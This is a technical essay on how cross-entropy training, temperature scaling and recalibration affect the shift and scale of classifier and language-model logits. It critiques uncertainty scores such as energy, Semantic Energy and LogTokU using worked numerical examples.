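Whether logits can store evidence in this way depends on the training loss. If the correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, or logsumexp(z) − z_y. Its derivative with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the p_k and the y_k sum to 1, so the derivatives sum to zero. For logits (2, 1, 0) with the first class correct, the derivatives are (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Because they always sum to zero, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't favor any particular overall level of the logits.

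The same cancellation applies to the weights of the final layer. The gradient for the weights of class k is (p_k − y_k)h, and these gradients also sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore keeps the average of the class weights, w̄, at its initial value. An input's mean logit is w̄·h plus the average bias, which is the same for all inputs. The mean logit therefore depends on the random initialisation and on features that the network learned for other purposes.

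Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step, also shrinks w̄. No gradient opposes this, so after long enough training w̄ approaches zero and the logits end up nearly centred. The Adam optimiser, which most language models use in some form, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so the steps no longer cancel exactly and w̄ can drift. Some language models also reuse their input word vectors as output weights, so updates from the input side change w̄ too.

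In a particular trained model, the common level may still correlate with familiarity. Familiar inputs often produce larger features, and if w̄ isn't zero, the size of the features affects the mean logit. Whether larger features raise or lower the mean depends on the direction of w̄, which the loss doesn't determine. Like any other measurement of a network's internal state, a score based on the common level may work, but it has to be checked for each model.

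The thought experiment with 3 and 3,000 exposures has the same problem. Once the model gives a, b and c a third of the probability each, the gradients from the three answers cancel on average, so further exposures cause no systematic change. Before that point, extra exposures remove probability from all the other tokens, and entropy can detect that change.

Ma and colleagues give two arguments that cross-entropy does control the level of the logits. One splits the loss into an evidential loss, −log((z_y + 1)/Σ(z_k + 1)), and a remainder that they describe as a constraint on the logits. The remainder contains the evidential loss with its sign reversed, so the two cancel and the sum is the ordinary cross-entropy. When the first class is the correct one, the parts are as follows:

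| Logits | Evidential part | Remainder | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| [20, 18] | 0.644 | −0.517 | 0.127 |
| [30, 28] | 0.660 | −0.533 | 0.127 |

Adding the constant raises the evidential part by 0.016 and lowers the remainder by 0.016, so the total does not change. Gradient descent depends only on the total. One could add and subtract any other function of the logits in the same way, and the decomposition would not be evidence that training controls that function.

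The other argument is a theorem that the sum of the largest logits always grows during training. In its proof, each step raises the right token's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. The sum over all tokens therefore doesn't change. With a step size of 1, the example moves from (2, 1, 0) to (2.335, 0.755, −0.090), and both lists sum to 3. The sum of the top two logits rises from 3 to 3.090 because the third logit falls by 0.090. The step widens the gap between the leading tokens and the rest, which is visible in the probabilities.

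LogTokU uses logits as Dirichlet parameters, which must be positive. Subtracting 25 from each logit in [20, 18] gives [−5, −7], which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but doesn't define a valid Dirichlet distribution. Even with positive logits, the mean of the Dirichlet distribution can differ from the model's prediction. For [20, 18], the mean is [0.526, 0.474], while softmax gives [0.88, 0.12].

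Ma and colleagues list distilled models, which learn to copy the output probabilities of a larger model, as a limitation of LogTokU. They say that such models lose the strength of evidence in their logits. But the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to logit k is p_k minus the larger model's probability for class k. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, as they do when a model is trained on labels. A model therefore learns no more about the common level of its logits from labels than from distillation.

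Some of the confusion comes from the word "scale". Ma and colleagues use it for the difference between [20, 18] and [30, 28], which is a shift. The conclusion of *Semantic Energy* similarly calls the cross-entropy loss invariant to the scale of the logits, when it is invariant to their shift. Scale affects the loss strongly: doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) when the first class is correct lowers it from 0.408 to 0.143. *Semantic Energy* also concedes in its conclusion that logits behave like energies only through initialisation and regularisation, which agrees with the gradient argument once "scale" is corrected to "shift".

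### The energy of centred logits

If training leaves a model's logits close to centred, the energy score loses its special status. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution to p averages log((1/K)/p_k) over the classes, so it equals −log K minus the mean log-probability. The mean log-probability is the mean logit minus the logsumexp. Rearranging gives

logsumexp(z) = mean(z) + log K + KL(uniform‖p)

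For the logits (2, 1, 0), the logsumexp is 2.408, which is the sum of the mean logit (1), log K (1.099) and KL(uniform‖p) (0.309), where K is the number of classes and p is the softmax output. Softmax removes the mean, and log K is the same for every input. Centred logits have a mean of zero, so their logsumexp equals KL(uniform‖p) + log K and can be computed from the probabilities alone. With a temperature T, the relation becomes T · logsumexp(z/T) = mean(z) + T log K + T · KL(uniform‖softmax(z/T)).

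The identity separates two advantages that people credit to the energy score: it reflects the common level of the logits, which only the mean provides, and it keeps growing after confidence has stopped. Akhavan Attar and colleagues emphasize the second. They show that as a network's logits grow in proportion, confidence approaches 1 and its derivative approaches zero, while the logsumexp keeps rising at a steady rate. When they trained a small network on two concentric rings of points, confidence and entropy were flat over most of the plane, while the energy kept changing with distance from the boundary between the rings.

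That argument is about scaling the logits, and softmax doesn't discard scale. KL(uniform‖p) keeps growing with the scale because it depends on how small the unlikely probabilities are. Doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) raises it from 0.309 to 1.044, and tripling them raises it to 1.952. The logit margin also grows without limit. KL(uniform‖p) and the margin are both functions of the probabilities, so the flat regions come from a weakness of confidence and entropy as summaries of a very certain prediction.

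The best-known figure in their paper compares two photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. A network classified the first correctly with a confidence of 1.0. It misclassified the second with a confidence of 0.998 and ranked the true class 27th. The logsumexps were 32.49 and 14.08. If both sets of logits are centred and the temperature is 1, the identity gives KL divergences of 27.9 and 9.5, and the whole difference in logsumexp comes from the probabilities. If the mean logits instead differ by 18.4, the whole difference comes from the shift. Distinguishing these cases requires the mean logit of each photograph as well as its energy.

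### What the experiments compared

Each of the experiments can show that the common level of the logits carries useful information only if a method that uses it beats a good method that doesn't, such as one based on log-probability, the logit margin or KL(uniform‖p). Beating a baseline that has saturated, or that is constant by construction, doesn't show that the level is useful.

Ma, Pan and colleagues compared *Semantic Energy* with semantic entropy on Chinese factual questions (CSQA) and English trivia questions (TriviaQA), using two models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. They also reported scores for the questions on which all the sampled answers had the same meaning.

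| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, one meaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

Semantic entropy is zero for every question in the last column, so it scores exactly 50% there, and any score with some relation to correctness would beat it. The overall gains of 2.8 to 5.9 points include these questions, so part of the gains comes from breaking ties in semantic entropy.

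The published comparison for Semantic Energy leaves out the obvious baseline, the average log-probability of the generated tokens. The method's derivation assumes for simplicity that the softmax denominator is the same at every token. Under that assumption, a logit and its log-probability differ by a constant, so the two measures would rank answers identically on questions where all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Logits can do better on those questions only if the denominator varies between tokens. The published results show that token scores add something to the grouping of answers by meaning, but not that the scores have to come from before softmax.

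The tests of LogTokU included log-probability and entropy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LogTokU beat entropy by 2.4 to 7.5 points of AUROC on six Llama models. The lead was smaller, 0.4 to 5.8 points, when a language model rather than a text-similarity score judged the answers. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the lead was 7.3 points when averaging over the 25 least reliable tokens, but 0.3 points when averaging over all tokens.

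These are proper baselines, and the gains are evidence that LogTokU does something useful. But the method makes several changes at once. It drops all but the largest logits, replaces exponentials with plain sums, and multiplies an aleatoric score by an epistemic one. Only the use of uncentred logits makes the score depend on a constant added to every logit. Rerunning LogTokU with the same constant added to all the logits would show how much its results depend on their arbitrary overall level. An entropy restricted to the same few tokens would show how much of the gain comes from ignoring unlikely tokens. The comparison also lacks a logit-margin baseline.

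A second LogTokU experiment uses a weaker baseline. The model labels the emotion in a tweet, then decides whether to add a second label, which gains a point if right and may lose one if wrong. The probability baseline adds a second label when the top probability is high, which is when the second label is least likely. A top probability of 0.95, for example, leaves at most 0.05 for the second label. LogTokU beat the best baseline by 1.6 to 11.4 points, but a rule based on the second label's own probability would have been a harder test.

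Akhavan Attar and colleagues studied conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The method gives each class a score, uses held-out labelled examples to find the threshold below which the chosen share of right classes fall, and returns every class under that threshold. Smaller sets are more useful at the same error level. One common score, APS, is the total probability of all classes the model considers more likely, plus a random part of the class's own probability. The energy-weighted version multiplies this by approximately the logsumexp, which gives familiar inputs higher scores and so smaller sets. A simpler score, LAC, uses only the probability of the class itself. The table gives average set sizes with and without energy weighting on CIFAR-100, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and Places365, a scene dataset.

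| Data and score | 10% error | 5% error | 2.5% error | 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, APS | 3.17 → 3.16 | 6.91 → 6.49 | 13.29 → 11.48 | 25.79 → 22.90 |
| CIFAR-100, LAC | 2.54 → 2.52 | 5.26 → 5.21 | 9.50 → 9.09 | 21.14 → 20.65 |
| ImageNet, APS | 1.60 → 1.66 | 3.99 → 3.84 | 11.72 → 10.11 | 39.08 → 32.93 |
| ImageNet, LAC | 1.49 → 1.48 | 2.68 → 2.68 | 5.48 → 5.42 | 14.79 → 13.89 |
| Places365, APS | 7.56 → 7.11 | 14.28 → 12.98 | 24.92 → 22.32 | 46.81 → 40.73 |
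| Places365, LAC | 6.21 → 6.19 | 11.36 → 11.11 | 19.55 → 19.28 | 37.12 → 35.28 |

Energy weighting clearly shrinks APS sets at low error levels. Averaged over 16 ImageNet networks at a 5% error level, it cut them from 7.98 classes to 6.87. But LAC without energy weighting gives smaller sets than APS with it in all twelve comparisons. On ImageNet at a 1% error level, the LAC sets have 14.79 classes and the APS sets have 32.93. Energy weighting changes the size of LAC sets much less, by 0 to 6%.

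Prediction sets should also be larger for harder images, and researchers designed APS for that purpose. At the 1% level on ImageNet, however, plain APS hardly did this. Its sets averaged 39.08 classes for images that the network classified correctly and 37.49 for images with the true class ranked between 11th and 100th. This is probably another effect of saturation, because the threshold is so close to 1 that tiny probabilities decide how many classes enter the set. Energy weighting cut the sets for the easy images to 32.31 classes. Plain LAC gave 10.77 classes for the easy images and 56.19 for those with the true class ranked between 51st and 100th. So most of what energy added to APS on these images was already available from the single softmax probability that LAC uses.

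The largest effect occurred when a network trained only on the CIFAR-100 classes was shown photographs of scenes. At a 10% error level, energy weighting raised the average APS set from 6.18 to 86.76 of the 100 classes, which is sensible because the images belong to none of them. RAPS and SAPS sets grew only from 3.70 to 5.53 and from 3.78 to 5.55. An APS score can't exceed 1, so whenever the energy weight falls below the threshold, every class passes and the set contains all 100. RAPS and SAPS prevent this by adding a penalty that grows with a class's rank. The APS result does show that the scenes had lower logsumexps than most of the ordinary images. No experiment weighted the scores by margin or KL(uniform‖p), so it is unknown whether the scenes also had lower values of either.

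One experiment weighted the scores by a function of the probabilities. Dividing APS by the entropy made the ImageNet sets larger, with 4.99 classes at the 5% level against 4.01 without weighting and 3.84 with the energy. Entropy is a poor divisor for confident predictions because it gives a few very certain images enormous weights. In a two-class prediction, raising the margin from 6 to 14 reduces the entropy by a factor of more than 1,000, while the logsumexp of the centred logits only rises from 3 to 7. The comparison shows that the form of the weighting matters, but not that the weight has to come from outside the probabilities.

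*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) compares raw logits with log-probabilities on the same text, which the other experiments do not. For each of 1,323 scientific papers, a language model read the background and the research question, then scored the paper's real hypothesis and 15 wrong ones. It scored each hypothesis by the average log-probability of its tokens and by the average of their raw logits. Across seven models and both scores, the real hypothesis came first for 33.0% of papers, against about 6% by chance and 16.6% for GPT-5 when asked to rank the candidates. The best result, 53.1%, came from raw logits in a model with one billion parameters, but the researchers picked it out afterwards as the highest of 14 combinations of model and score.

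Raw logits helped some models substantially and failed for others, and Rajwal and colleagues call the reason an open question. Such variation is what one would expect if the common level depends on accidents of training, but it isn't proof, because the two scores differ by more than the shift. The logit of a token y satisfies

z_y = log p_y + mean(z) + log K + KL(uniform‖p)

which for the top class of the example is −0.408 + 1 + 1.099 + 0.309 = 2. A raw logit adds both the mean and the KL divergence to the log-probability, and the KL divergence is available from the probabilities. A third score, the centred logit z_y − mean(z), would separate them. If it did as well as the raw logit, the gains would come from the rest of the distribution and not from the shift. The test needs no new training and no further runs of the models, only the mean of the logits at each token, and it would work equally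 well for LogTokU and Semantic Energy.

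## Multiplying every logit by a constant

Scaling up a prediction's logits lowers its entropy, as the halved and doubled versions of the running example showed. How fast the entropy falls depends on how widely the logits vary.

### The slope of the entropy

Let p be the softmax of βz, and let μ be the average logit under p, which is p_1 z_1 + … + p_K z_K. The logarithm of each probability is

log p_i = βz_i − logsumexp(βz)

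As β rises, the first term changes at the rate z_i and the logsumexp changes at the rate μ. So log p_i changes at the rate z_i − μ, and p_i at the rate p_i(z_i − μ). A class gains probability if its logit is above the current average, μ, and loses probability if its logit is below μ.

The average itself also moves. Summing z_i · p_i(z_i − μ) over the classes gives the variance of the logits under p, so μ rises at the rate Var(z). The entropy is logsumexp(βz) − βμ. Its derivative has a μ from the logsumexp, a −μ from the factor β, and a −β·Var(z) from the change in μ. The first two cancel, which leaves

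dH/dβ = −β·Var(z)

This is Mattei and Loureiro's proof, which follows a standard calculation in statistical physics. The variance is zero only if all the logits are equal, so otherwise the entropy strictly decreases as β grows. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) proves the same result in terms of temperature. The entropy's slope with respect to T is Var(z)/T³. The paper's printed formula has T² instead of T³, but this error doesn't affect the sign.

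For z = (2, 1, 0) at β = 1, the probability-weighted average logit is 1.575 and the average squared logit, weighted the same way, is 2.906, so the variance is 2.906 − 1.575² = 0.424. The slope of the entropy with respect to β is therefore −0.424, and raising β by 0.01 lowers the entropy by about 0.004 nats. The probabilities change with β, so the variance has to be recomputed at each value.

| β | Variance of the logits | Slope of the entropy | Entropy (nats) |
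|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.646 | −0.162 | 1.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.590 | −0.295 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 0.424 | −0.424 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.159 | −0.317 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 0.019 | −0.076 | 0.093 |

The slope is steepest at a β of about 1.15. At lower β the factor β is small, and at much higher β the variance is small because nearly all the probability is on one class.

Networks differ in scale by ratios, so it can be more useful to consider the effect of a 1% change in scale. A 1% increase lowers the entropy by about 1% of β²·Var(z), which is also the variance of the log-probabilities. The sensitivity of entropy to scale can therefore be calculated from the probabilities alone. In the example, a 1% increase lowers the entropy by 0.004 nats at β = 1 and by 0.006 at β = 2. Two inputs with the same entropy can have different variances, which is why applying the same change of scale to all inputs can reorder them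 by entropy.

### Very small and very large scales

When β is close to 0, the probabilities are nearly equal and the variance is close to its value under the uniform distribution. The slope is then about −β times that fixed variance, and adding it up from zero gives

H ≈ log K − β²·Var(z)/2, with the variance taken under the uniform distribution

The uniform variance of (2, 1, 0) is 2/3, so the approximation is 1.099 − β²/3. It gives 1.078 at β = 0.25, which is correct to three decimals, and 1.015 at β = 0.5, where the true value is 1.020. At β = 1 it gives 0.765, well below the true value of 0.832. Every class counts equally in this variance, including those with probability near zero, which in a language model are tens of thousands of tokens.

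When β is large, only the logit margin matters. Write m for the margin. The runner-up is e^(−βm) times as probable as the top class, and all the other classes are far less probable still, so

1 − confidence ≈ e^(−βm)

In the example, the margin m is 1. At β = 2, the approximation e^(−βm) gives 0.135 for the total probability of the other classes, and the true value is 0.133. At β = 4, both are 0.0183. Doubling β roughly squares this probability, so at β = 8 it is about 0.0003. The entropy is approximately (1 + βm)e^(−βm), so it falls nearly as fast. If several classes tie for second place, both approximations are multiplied by the number of tied classes.

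When β is small, confidence is about 1/K + β(z_1 − z̄)/K, where z_1 is the top logit and z̄ is the mean logit, so it depends on how far the top logit is above the mean. When β is large, confidence depends on how far the top logit is above the second-highest logit.

### Majorisation

Entropy and other measures of uncertainty can disagree. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, give the predictions (0.59, 0.25, 0.15, 0.01) and (0.58, 0.40, 0.01, 0.01) as an example. The second is more uncertain as measured by confidence, which is lower, but less uncertain as measured by entropy, which is 0.775 nats against 0.988 for the first.

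Majorisation is a stricter comparison. Sort each list of probabilities from largest to smallest and compute the running totals. One list majorises another if each of its running totals is at least as large as the other's. In the pair above, the first totals are 0.59 and 0.58, which favours the first list, and the second totals are 0.84 and 0.98, which favours the second. Neither list majorises the other. For the running example, the totals line up at every position:

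| Version | Top class | Top two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved (β = 0.5) | 0.506 | 0.814 | 1 |
| Original (β = 1) | 0.665 | 0.910 | 1 |
| Doubled (β = 2) | 0.867 | 0.984 | 1 |

Equivalently, one list of probabilities majorises another if you can turn the first into the second by repeatedly moving probability from a more probable class to a less probable one, each time moving no more than the gap between them. Moving 0.127 from the first class to the second and 0.074 from the first to the third turns the prediction from the doubled logits into the original.

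The general theorem is that a larger β always gives a distribution that majorises the one from a smaller β. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to Marshall and Olkin (1965), in *Norms and inequalities for condition numbers*, who needed it for a problem about matrices. Dabah and Tirer found a short proof that uses only the running totals. Take a class i among the L most probable and a class j outside them, and let T be at least 1. Since z_i ≥ z_j,

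exp(z_i)·exp(z_j/T) ≥ exp(z_i/T)·exp(z_j)

because the left side divided by the right is exp((z_i − z_j)(1 − 1/T)), which is at least 1. Adding up these inequalities over all such pairs shows that the odds of the top L classes against the rest can't rise when T goes from 1 to a larger value. In the example, the odds of the top two classes against the third fall from 10.1 at T = 1 to 4.4 at T = 2. Lower odds mean a lower running total. The drop is strict unless T = 1, L covers all the classes, or all the logits are equal.

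Mattei and Loureiro define "majorises" the wrong way round. They say that π majorises ρ when the sum of φ(π_k) is no larger than the sum of φ(ρ_k) for every convex function φ. In standard usage, ρ then majorises π, and π is the flatter list. For example, the doubled prediction majorises the original, and the sum of squares, which is convex, is 0.765 for the doubled prediction and 0.511 for the original. They also write that the flatter list has the smaller entropy, but it has the larger. Their theorem about β is correct if one reads its majorisation symbol in the standard way.

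The theorem covers any measure that never falls when probability moves from a more probable class to a less probable one. Such measures include Shannon entropy, the Rényi entropies (a family that weights the probable classes more or less heavily), one minus the confidence, and the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Changing the scale of a single prediction's logits therefore never raises one of these measures while lowering another, although they can rank two unrelated predictions differently, as in Qian and colleagues' example.

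The gaps between probabilities are less predictable. Qian and colleagues point out that raising the temperature can widen the gap between two classes' probabilities, even though it shrinks every gap between logits. In the running example, the gap between the second and third classes is 0.101 for the doubled logits, 0.155 for the original and 0.121 for the halved ones. A class's probability can also rise and then fall as β increases. With logits (2, 1.9, 0), the second class has a probability of 0.333 at β = 0, 0.446 at β = 2 and 0.269 at β = 10.

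The probability margin, the gap between the top two probabilities, grows with the multiplier β whenever there is a single top class. Its rate of change is p_1(z_1 − μ) − p_2(z_2 − μ), where μ is the mean of the logits weighted by their softmax probabilities. If z_2 is above μ, the first product is larger than the second, and if z_2 is below μ, both terms add to the rate. This result doesn't follow from majorisation, since (0.5, 0.5, 0) majorises (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) but has the smaller margin.

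### Comparing one prediction with another

Majorisation determines the direction in which each prediction changes, but not how two predictions compare afterwards. In conformal prediction, for example, an APS score is essentially a running total of probabilities, so raising the temperature lowers every score. This also lowers the threshold for entering the set, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the sets grow or shrink.

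Dabah and Tirer measured this on six combinations of network and image collection. Fitting a temperature made the average APS set larger in all six. For one network on CIFAR-100, with a fitted temperature of 1.52, the average APS set grew from 5.31 to 9.14 classes, while the average LAC set shrank from 1.62 to 1.57. About a third of the images got larger APS sets, about half kept sets of the same size, and a small minority got smaller ones. Their explanation is that a typical image has one dominant class, so its running totals fall further than those of the hard images that determine the threshold. One advantage of the larger sets was that, among the 5% of classes where coverage was furthest from the 90% target, the average deviation fell from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points.

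### Averages of tempered predictions

The theorem does not hold for averages either. Mattei and Loureiro warn that raising the temperature may not make the class proportions (the average prediction over a dataset) more even. Suppose a dataset's two inputs have predictions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.01, 0.99) at β = 1. The average is (0.305, 0.695), with entropy 0.615 nats. At β = 4 the predictions are (0.835, 0.165) and almost exactly (0, 1), and their average is (0.418, 0.582), with entropy 0.679 nats. Raising the temperature by lowering β from 4 to 1 therefore increases the entropy of each prediction but decreases the entropy of the average.

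The same numbers could come from two models given one input. Lowering β from 4 to 1 then raises the aleatoric part of the uncertainty from 0.224 to 0.365 nats and reduces the epistemic part from 0.456 to 0.251 nats. Each model's preferred class stays the same, so the amount of uncertainty this method attributes to disagreement depends on the scale of the logits.

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that a shared temperature can change which class an ensemble predicts. If two models predict (0.6, 0.4) and a third predicts (0.05, 0.95), the average is (0.417, 0.583) and the ensemble predicts the second class. Tripling all the logits changes the average to (0.514, 0.486), so the ensemble predicts the first class, although each model's predicted class stays the same. Applying the temperature after averaging avoids this, because the average is a single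 distribution and everything proved above applies to it.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Qian and colleagues show by example that raising the temperature can lower the entropy of an averaged prediction. But they also averaged 200 predictions per image from each of five networks, randomly switching off parts of the network for each prediction. In that test, temperature scaling raised the entropy of the average for every street-number image they tested. Versions of one network probably disagree less sharply than the models in the examples above. Text raises a related problem, because each token's distribution depends on the tokens already drawn.

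### The only linear recalibration that keeps every predicted class

Temperature scaling is the simplest of a family of recalibration methods. Matrix scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed alongside it in 2017, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix, b is a list of K numbers, and K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, this means fitting 1,001,000 numbers on held-out data, compared with one for temperature scaling. Matrix scaling can also change the predicted class. For example, multiplying only the second logit of (2, 1, 0) by 2.5 gives (2, 2.5, 0), which moves the prediction from the first class to the second.

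Mattei and Loureiro prove that a linear recalibration keeps the predicted class for every possible list of logits only if it has the form

new logits = βz + (α·z + γ), with the same number α·z + γ added to every class

where β is positive and α and γ are arbitrary. This is a change of scale followed by a shift, and softmax removes the shift. So the only linear recalibration that never changes a predicted class is temperature scaling.

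The proof uses a few simple lists of logits. If all the logits are zero, all the classes tie, so their outputs must also tie, which means that all the entries of b are equal. The proof then compares a list with ones in classes i, j and k and zeros elsewhere with a list that has ones only in i and k. Classes i and k tie in both lists, so their outputs must be equal in both cases. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that logit j contributes equally to the outputs of classes i and k. The off-diagonal entries in each column of W are therefore equal. A list of all ones then shows that each diagonal entry exceeds the common value in its column by the same amount, β, and a list with a single one shows that β is positive. The two-class case needs a slightly different argument.

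The condition "for every possible list of logits" includes exact ties and combinations that a given network never produces, so a fitted matrix close to β times the identity could leave every prediction on a real dataset unchanged. A recalibration that does change some predictions may also make a network more accurate if the network systematically favours some classes. Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling over matrix scaling specifically for very accurate classifiers, and they note that carefully regularised matrix scaling can compete with it.

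A more flexible method that always keeps the predicted class must therefore be nonlinear, so its output can again depend on the shift. Qian and colleagues pass each logit through the curve g(z) = −(1/a)·log(1 + exp(−a(z − b))), with a and b fitted on held-out data. The curve always rises, so the classes stay in order, and its slope is below 1, so the gaps shrink. They shrink more at higher logits because the curve flattens as z grows. With a = 1 and b = 0, the logits (2, 1, 0) give (0.417, 0.346, 0.237). Adding 10 to each logit first gives an almost uniform prediction, and subtracting 10 gives, to three decimals, the softmax of the original logits, (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

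Fitting b compensates for a shift that is the same for every input, but not for one that varies between inputs. Ordinary training doesn't control how the shift varies, so two networks with identical predictions could have different predictions after recalibration. On five CIFAR-100 networks, the curve still reduced calibration error more than temperature scaling. Qian and colleagues also tried learning a separate shift for each input from its logits. This tended to reduce calibration error a little further, but it made the networks worse at detecting images from other datasets, except when the curve had to shrink the gaps at least as much as the best single temperature.

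### How each measure responds

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, study confidence measures that need only a network's logits. Four common ones (confidence, entropy, the Gini index and the probability margin) depend only on the probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged.

The logit margin grows in proportion to the scale, so using the same temperature for every input changes the margins but not the order of the inputs when ranked by margin. Cattelan and Silva note this for both the logit margin and the maximum logit. The maximum logit and the energy score depend on both shift and scale, and the effects interact. Doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) raises the maximum from 2 to 4, but doubling the equivalent log-probabilities lowers it from −0.408 to −0.816.

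Cattelan and Silva also use a score that doesn't change when the logits are shifted or multiplied by a positive constant. They divide the centred logits by their norm, a measure of their overall size, and take the largest entry. With the Euclidean norm, the example's centred logits (1, 0, −1) become (0.707, 0, −0.707), so the score is 0.707. Like any score unaffected by the shift, it can be computed from the probabilities alone. The drawback is that (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) get the same score, although their softmax predictions are very different.

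The table applies each measure to the running example. The last two columns describe a prediction with a single top class.

| Measure | (2, 1, 0) | Plus 10 | Doubled | Adding c to every logit | Multiplying by β > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.867 | No change | Rises |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.441 | No change | Falls |
| Gini index | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.235 | No change | Falls |
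| Probability margin | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.750 | No change | Rises |
| Logit margin | 1 | 1 | 2 | No change | Multiplied by β |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 12 | 4 | Rises by c | Multiplied by β |
| Energy score | −2.408 | −12.408 | −4.143 | Falls by c | Rises or falls |
| Largest centred logit divided by the norm | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | No change | No change |
| Order of the classes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | No change | No change |

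## What sets the scale of a trained model's logits

The scale of a network's logits depends on the size of the final layer's weights and of the numbers entering that layer, both of which change throughout training. Training moves the scale towards the value with the lowest log loss on the training examples. Sometimes no such value exists, and when one does, a different scale may give a lower log loss on new inputs.

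### Growth during training

Suppose we multiply the example logits (2, 1, 0) by β. The table gives the log loss when the first class is correct and when the second class is correct.

| β | Log loss, first class right | Log loss, second class right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 1.408 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 2.143 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 8.000 |

The slope of the loss with respect to the scale β is μ − z_y, where μ is the probability-weighted average logit and z_y is the logit of the correct class. Unless all the logits are equal, μ is below the largest logit at every finite β, so the slope is always negative when the correct class has the largest logit. If another class has the largest logit, the slope is positive once β is large enough, and the loss then grows roughly linearly with β. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, a larger scale lowers the loss on all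 of them, so no finite scale minimizes the loss.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, while the length of the weights grows without limit. The length grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. In the example, the slope at large β is about −e^(−β), so each further unit of β takes about e times as long as the one before. The scale of the finished classifier therefore depends on when training stopped.

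This also explains why the log loss on held-out data can rise while accuracy is still improving. As the scale grows, the loss on a wrong prediction keeps increasing, but the loss on a correct one is already small and can't fall below zero.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to deep networks in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*. They treated the logits as a vector with a direction and a length, and showed that increasing the length always lowers the loss for a correctly classified input. They therefore divided the logits by their length during training, so that the network could lower its loss only by changing the direction.

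Other loss functions don't reward growth in this way. Squared error, for example, rises again once an output overshoots its target of 0 or 1. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compared log loss with squared error in networks trained by predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation. The logit vectors had a length of 11.5 with log loss and 0.78 with squared error.

Label smoothing keeps log loss but changes the targets. It takes a small share ε of the probability from the right class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With three classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) instead of (1, 0, 0). The loss on the example logits is then lowest at a β of about 2.38. If the network can set every logit freely, the loss is lowest when the right class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 28, or 3.33. With 1,000 classes, this gap is 9.1. These limits depend on ε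 and K, not on how often the network is right, so a three-class network that is right 99% of the time but has a confidence of 0.933 is underconfident. Weight decay also limits the scale by penalizing large weights, and that limit depends on the strength of the decay.

### Fitting the optimal temperature

Temperature scaling corrects this by refitting the scale after training, using labelled examples that the network has not seen. Guo and colleagues popularized it in 2017, but according to Mattei and Loureiro, David Cox used a version of it in 1958 to test whether a two-class model's probabilities were calibrated. A fitted β above 1 meant that the probabilities varied too little, and one below 1 meant that they varied too much.

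The network runs once on each held-out example, and the logits are all that the fitting needs. For an example with logits z and right class y,

observed loss = logsumexp(βz) − βz_y

expected loss = logsumexp(βz) − βμ

The expected loss is the average loss if the model's own probabilities were correct, which is the entropy of the prediction. Subtracting gives β(μ − z_y), which is β times the slope of the loss. Averaged over the held-out examples,

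slope of the log loss = (average observed loss − average entropy) / β

β should be lowered if the observed loss is larger than the entropy, because the model is then overconfident, and raised if the loss is smaller. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss is convex in β, because its second derivative is the average variance of the logits under the model's probabilities, which is never negative. Any local minimum that a search finds is therefore a global minimum.

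Suppose ten held-out examples all have logits (4, 2, 0). The first class is correct for six of them, the second for three and the third for one. A search that keeps halving the interval goes as follows.

| β | Observed log loss | Average entropy | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.143 | 0.441 | Lower β |
| 0.5 | 0.908 | 0.832 | Lower β |
| 0.25 | 0.930 | 1.020 | Raise β |
| 0.375 | 0.903 | 0.934 | Raise β |
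| 0.417 | 0.901 | 0.901 | Stop |

The optimal temperature is 1/0.417, or about 2.4, which gives probabilities of (0.616, 0.268, 0.116). These are close to the observed frequencies of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) but not equal to them, because a single temperature can't fit all three. Mattei and Loureiro also describe an alternative by Clarté and colleagues, which chooses the temperature that makes average confidence equal accuracy. Here it would give a β of 0.391 and a confidence of exactly 0.6.

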